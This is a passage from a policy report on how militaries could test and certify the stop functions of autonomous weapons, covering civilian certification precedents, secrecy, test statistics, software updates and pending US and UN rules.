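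| Independent stop path | Separate termination equipment on ranges; credit for independent safeguards in MIL-STD-882E | Yes for a firing circuit; only partly for an aircraft that must keep flying |
| Third-party assessment, such as by a notified body | Safety boards and senior officials, nearly all inside the ministry | Yes, if the assessors have security clearance and report outside the programme |
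| Safety case | Required in British defence contracts | Yes, but an independent reviewer has to challenge it |
| Periodic tests | Armies test samples of stored ammunition | Yes for electronics; a test that fires the explosive destroys the weapon |
| Re-assessment after software updates | Directive 3000.09 requires new tests to check that changes haven't weakened safety features | Yes, if the stop path is separate and its tests are automatic |
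| Data recorder | The Senate's draft law would require records of how a system selected targets | Harder, because an expendable weapon destroys its own recorder |
| Incident reporting | The same draft would create a repository of failures and near misses | Yes, with secret details in a restricted version |

Investigators can't recover a recorder from a munition that has exploded, but the operator's console can keep a copy of every command and status message. Munitions on test flights with dummy warheads can also carry recorders. Jamming will leave gaps in the console's record just when the stop is most likely to fail, so investigators will depend heavily on those test flights.

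### Where armed forces already buy to civilian standards

Military aviation is the best precedent. The US Air Force's KC-46 tanker is a modified Boeing 767. The Federal Aviation Administration, the civilian regulator, certified the basic aircraft and then its conversion into a tanker, so the military got an outside examiner without having to create one. NATO's airworthiness code for larger fixed-wing drones, STANAG 4671, similarly adapts a European civilian code for light aeroplanes.

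These arrangements work because a tanker and an airliner must both stay in the air. A munition that has broken off its attack must still fly to its ditching area, so a certificate that a drone can fly safely is useful evidence about that part of stopping it, but not about whether the warhead will disarm.

American safety standards for road vehicles, by contrast, do not apply to vehicles that manufacturers build for the armed forces under contractual specifications. The contract sets the braking requirements instead, so an army that wants an armed robotic vehicle to meet civilian stopping standards has to include them in the contract.

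### Secrecy and self-certification

The need for secrecy is a serious objection to outside certification. An enemy who learned that a munition ditches after a minute without a signal would know how long to jam it. The stop function's timing and radio frequencies, and the faults found in tests, are therefore legitimate secrets.

Carefully chosen assessors should test a weapon's stop function. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to oversee safety at the plants that make and dismantle American nuclear weapons. The board is independent of the Energy Department, which runs the plants, and its staff have security clearances that let them inspect secret work. It can't order a plant to close, but it publishes recommendations, without classified details, and the energy secretary must answer them publicly. A similar board for autonomous weapons could inspect their stop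 circuits and publish a list of the types that passed.

The Pentagon has withheld more than technical details. *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (DefenseScoop, 2023) describes months of questions about how the department was carrying out its new review process. Security is a weak reason for withholding the number of weapons reviewed and rejected, because an enemy would learn very little from it.

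The larger difficulty is that the ministry buying a weapon also certifies it. A factory owner who buys an unsafe press faces inspectors and injured workers' lawyers, but a ministry that accepts a poor stop function answers mostly to itself, and many of the people at risk live in another country. Blanchard and colleagues include external audits, certification and obligatory reporting among the measures that would lower the risk of autonomous weapons. They say a certificate from a recognised body typically indicates lower risk, though a certificate for the aircraft alone wouldn't justify that conclusion about its stop function.

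It also matters whom the tester reports to. According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the Senate committee's draft defence bill would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own operational test authority. Its testers would understand the weapons and how soldiers use them, but they would work for a commander whose purpose is to field more of these weapons. Britain's separate aviation regulator is a better model, and it doesn't require disclosing secrets outside the ministry.

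### Small batches and frequent updates

Showing with 95% confidence that a stop works at least 999 times in 1,000, the figure used on missile ranges, takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. An army that buys 300 munitions can't run that many trials on complete weapons. If it tested 59 of them and every stop worked, it would have 95% confidence only that the stop works at least 95% of the time (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05).

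An army could test its stop functions much better by putting the same stop module in many weapons. The module would contain the receiver, the timer and the switch that cuts the firing circuit. A bench rig that ran one trial a minute would finish 3,000 in just over two days, and the result would count for every weapon that used the module in the same way. The army would still need flight trials to find out whether vibration loosens the connector or whether the warhead's electronics keep enough charge to fire after the switch opens. However, a flaw in the module could affect every type of weapon that used it at once.

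In a war, a maker may update a drone's software every two weeks to counter new jamming, so a three-month safety review would always be several versions behind. Directive 3000.09 requires regression tests after a change, with automated tools where feasible. These tests repeat old ones to check whether the change broke something that used to work. They could be short if the stop module runs its own software and the update touches only navigation. They can't be skipped, because the new navigation software might draw too much power or send the module too many messages.

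A Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 requires human review and approval of AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Teams must also record which AI models and versions they used. A reviewer can still approve a mistake, but these records help an investigator trace a faulty stop to the change that caused it.

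Hegseth's counter-drone memo bars a service from reviewing the same system for the same use again unless a material change creates new risk, and it requires approvers to use work that another service has already done. ExecutiveGov reports that approvers can also give interim approval when tests indicate a low or manageable risk, and that commanders should weigh the danger of delay. This is reasonable for weapons that protect people from drones, since delay leaves those people unprotected. But a new enemy jammer could block the stop command and make the old test result out of date without any change to the weapon. The "use case" should therefore include the enemy's equipment.

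### Test ranges and combat

A stop that works on a clear desert range may fail in a city full of radio signals. Learned software adds to this risk because its performance can deteriorate quickly outside the conditions it was trained on. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) give the example of a weapon trained on varied landscapes but validated only in temperate Europe, which may then perform badly in the tropics. They argue that existing certification procedures suit conventional weapons but offer little clarity on measures for AI, and that no binding standards govern the design or validation of military AI.

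A plain timer and switch are less vulnerable to this problem than the targeting software, which is another reason to test them separately. Testers can heat them, shake them and jam their receiver. A separate team should also try to defeat the stop, since accidental faults are unlikely to resemble a clever enemy's attack. The June memorandum called for standard test methods for national-security AI by early October and for planners to include an AI test range in their roadmap, if Congress funds it.

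The Pentagon now wants to rely more on performance in the field. Hegseth started Project Agincourt on 30 September to speed up the adoption of autonomous systems. The project's leaders wrote in October that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper" and that results in competitions, exercises and combat would determine which survive, as reported in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*.

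Field evidence is valuable, but it mainly shows how a weapon performs when nobody stops it. A munition with a broken stop circuit could hit every target in an exercise, and one that correctly broke off its attack might be scored as a miss. The organisers could correct this by ordering an unannounced stop in one of every ten attacks and disqualifying any weapon that continues its attack. Over 600 attacks, this would give 60 stop trials, enough to detect a stop function that fails one time in ten, but not one that fails one time in 1,000.

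### The proposal in Congress

The most detailed recent American proposal is in the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require autonomous weapons to include methods for "intervention or termination", fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control, monitoring data for the operator and records of target selection. It would also put the existing review process into law.

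As with Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the word "or" allows a weak design in which an operator could redirect a weapon but not end its attack. The summary mentions neither a stopping time nor a failure limit. The draft would require the Pentagon's office for operational testing to confirm that weapons work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. But the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, which would probably reduce how much testing it does.

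The provisions largely follow the bill by Democratic Senators Reed and Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted them. They also include parts of a proposal by Senator Mark Kelly. According to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, Kelly aims to keep humans in authority over lethal force.

The obstacle so far has been a separate dispute over the war with Iran, which led Senate Democrats to block their chamber's whole defence bill in July, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*. The House passed its own version that month, and negotiators were still working on a final text in November, as Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reported. If the final text omits the stop provisions, they may return. Democrats won both chambers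 on 3 November, and Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee from January, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

### Rules that bind only one side

A strict stopping standard could put an army at a disadvantage against an enemy with none, because a weapon that stops attacking when jammed is easier to beat than one that continues. Making the stop more reliable doesn't add to this disadvantage. A circuit that works 999 times in 1,000 when its own operator presses the button helps the enemy no more than one that works nine times in ten, and it also protects the army's own pilots. Armed forces adopted strict fuze limits without waiting for their enemies to do the same, because a shell that explodes early can kill its own crew.

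An international rule would help with the parts that carry a cost, but the UN talks have moved away from engineering requirements. In September a group of government experts finished a report meant to provide the elements of an agreement on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that states including Russia and the United States weakened the text, and that the final version dropped its references to design and development, predictability, reliability and traceability. A standard for stop functions would have to build on those terms.

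The talks' parent conference met in November. About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Løvold (2026) reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", so the states agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus instead. The experts have two years and may recommend making the instrument binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The Red Cross, which wanted an immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty, said it regretted the outcome.

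A smaller group of states could go ahead sooner. NATO members already share an airworthiness code for drones, and they could agree on a common stop test in the same way. They would have a practical reason to, because in a joint operation one country's soldiers may be in the line of fire of another country's weapons.
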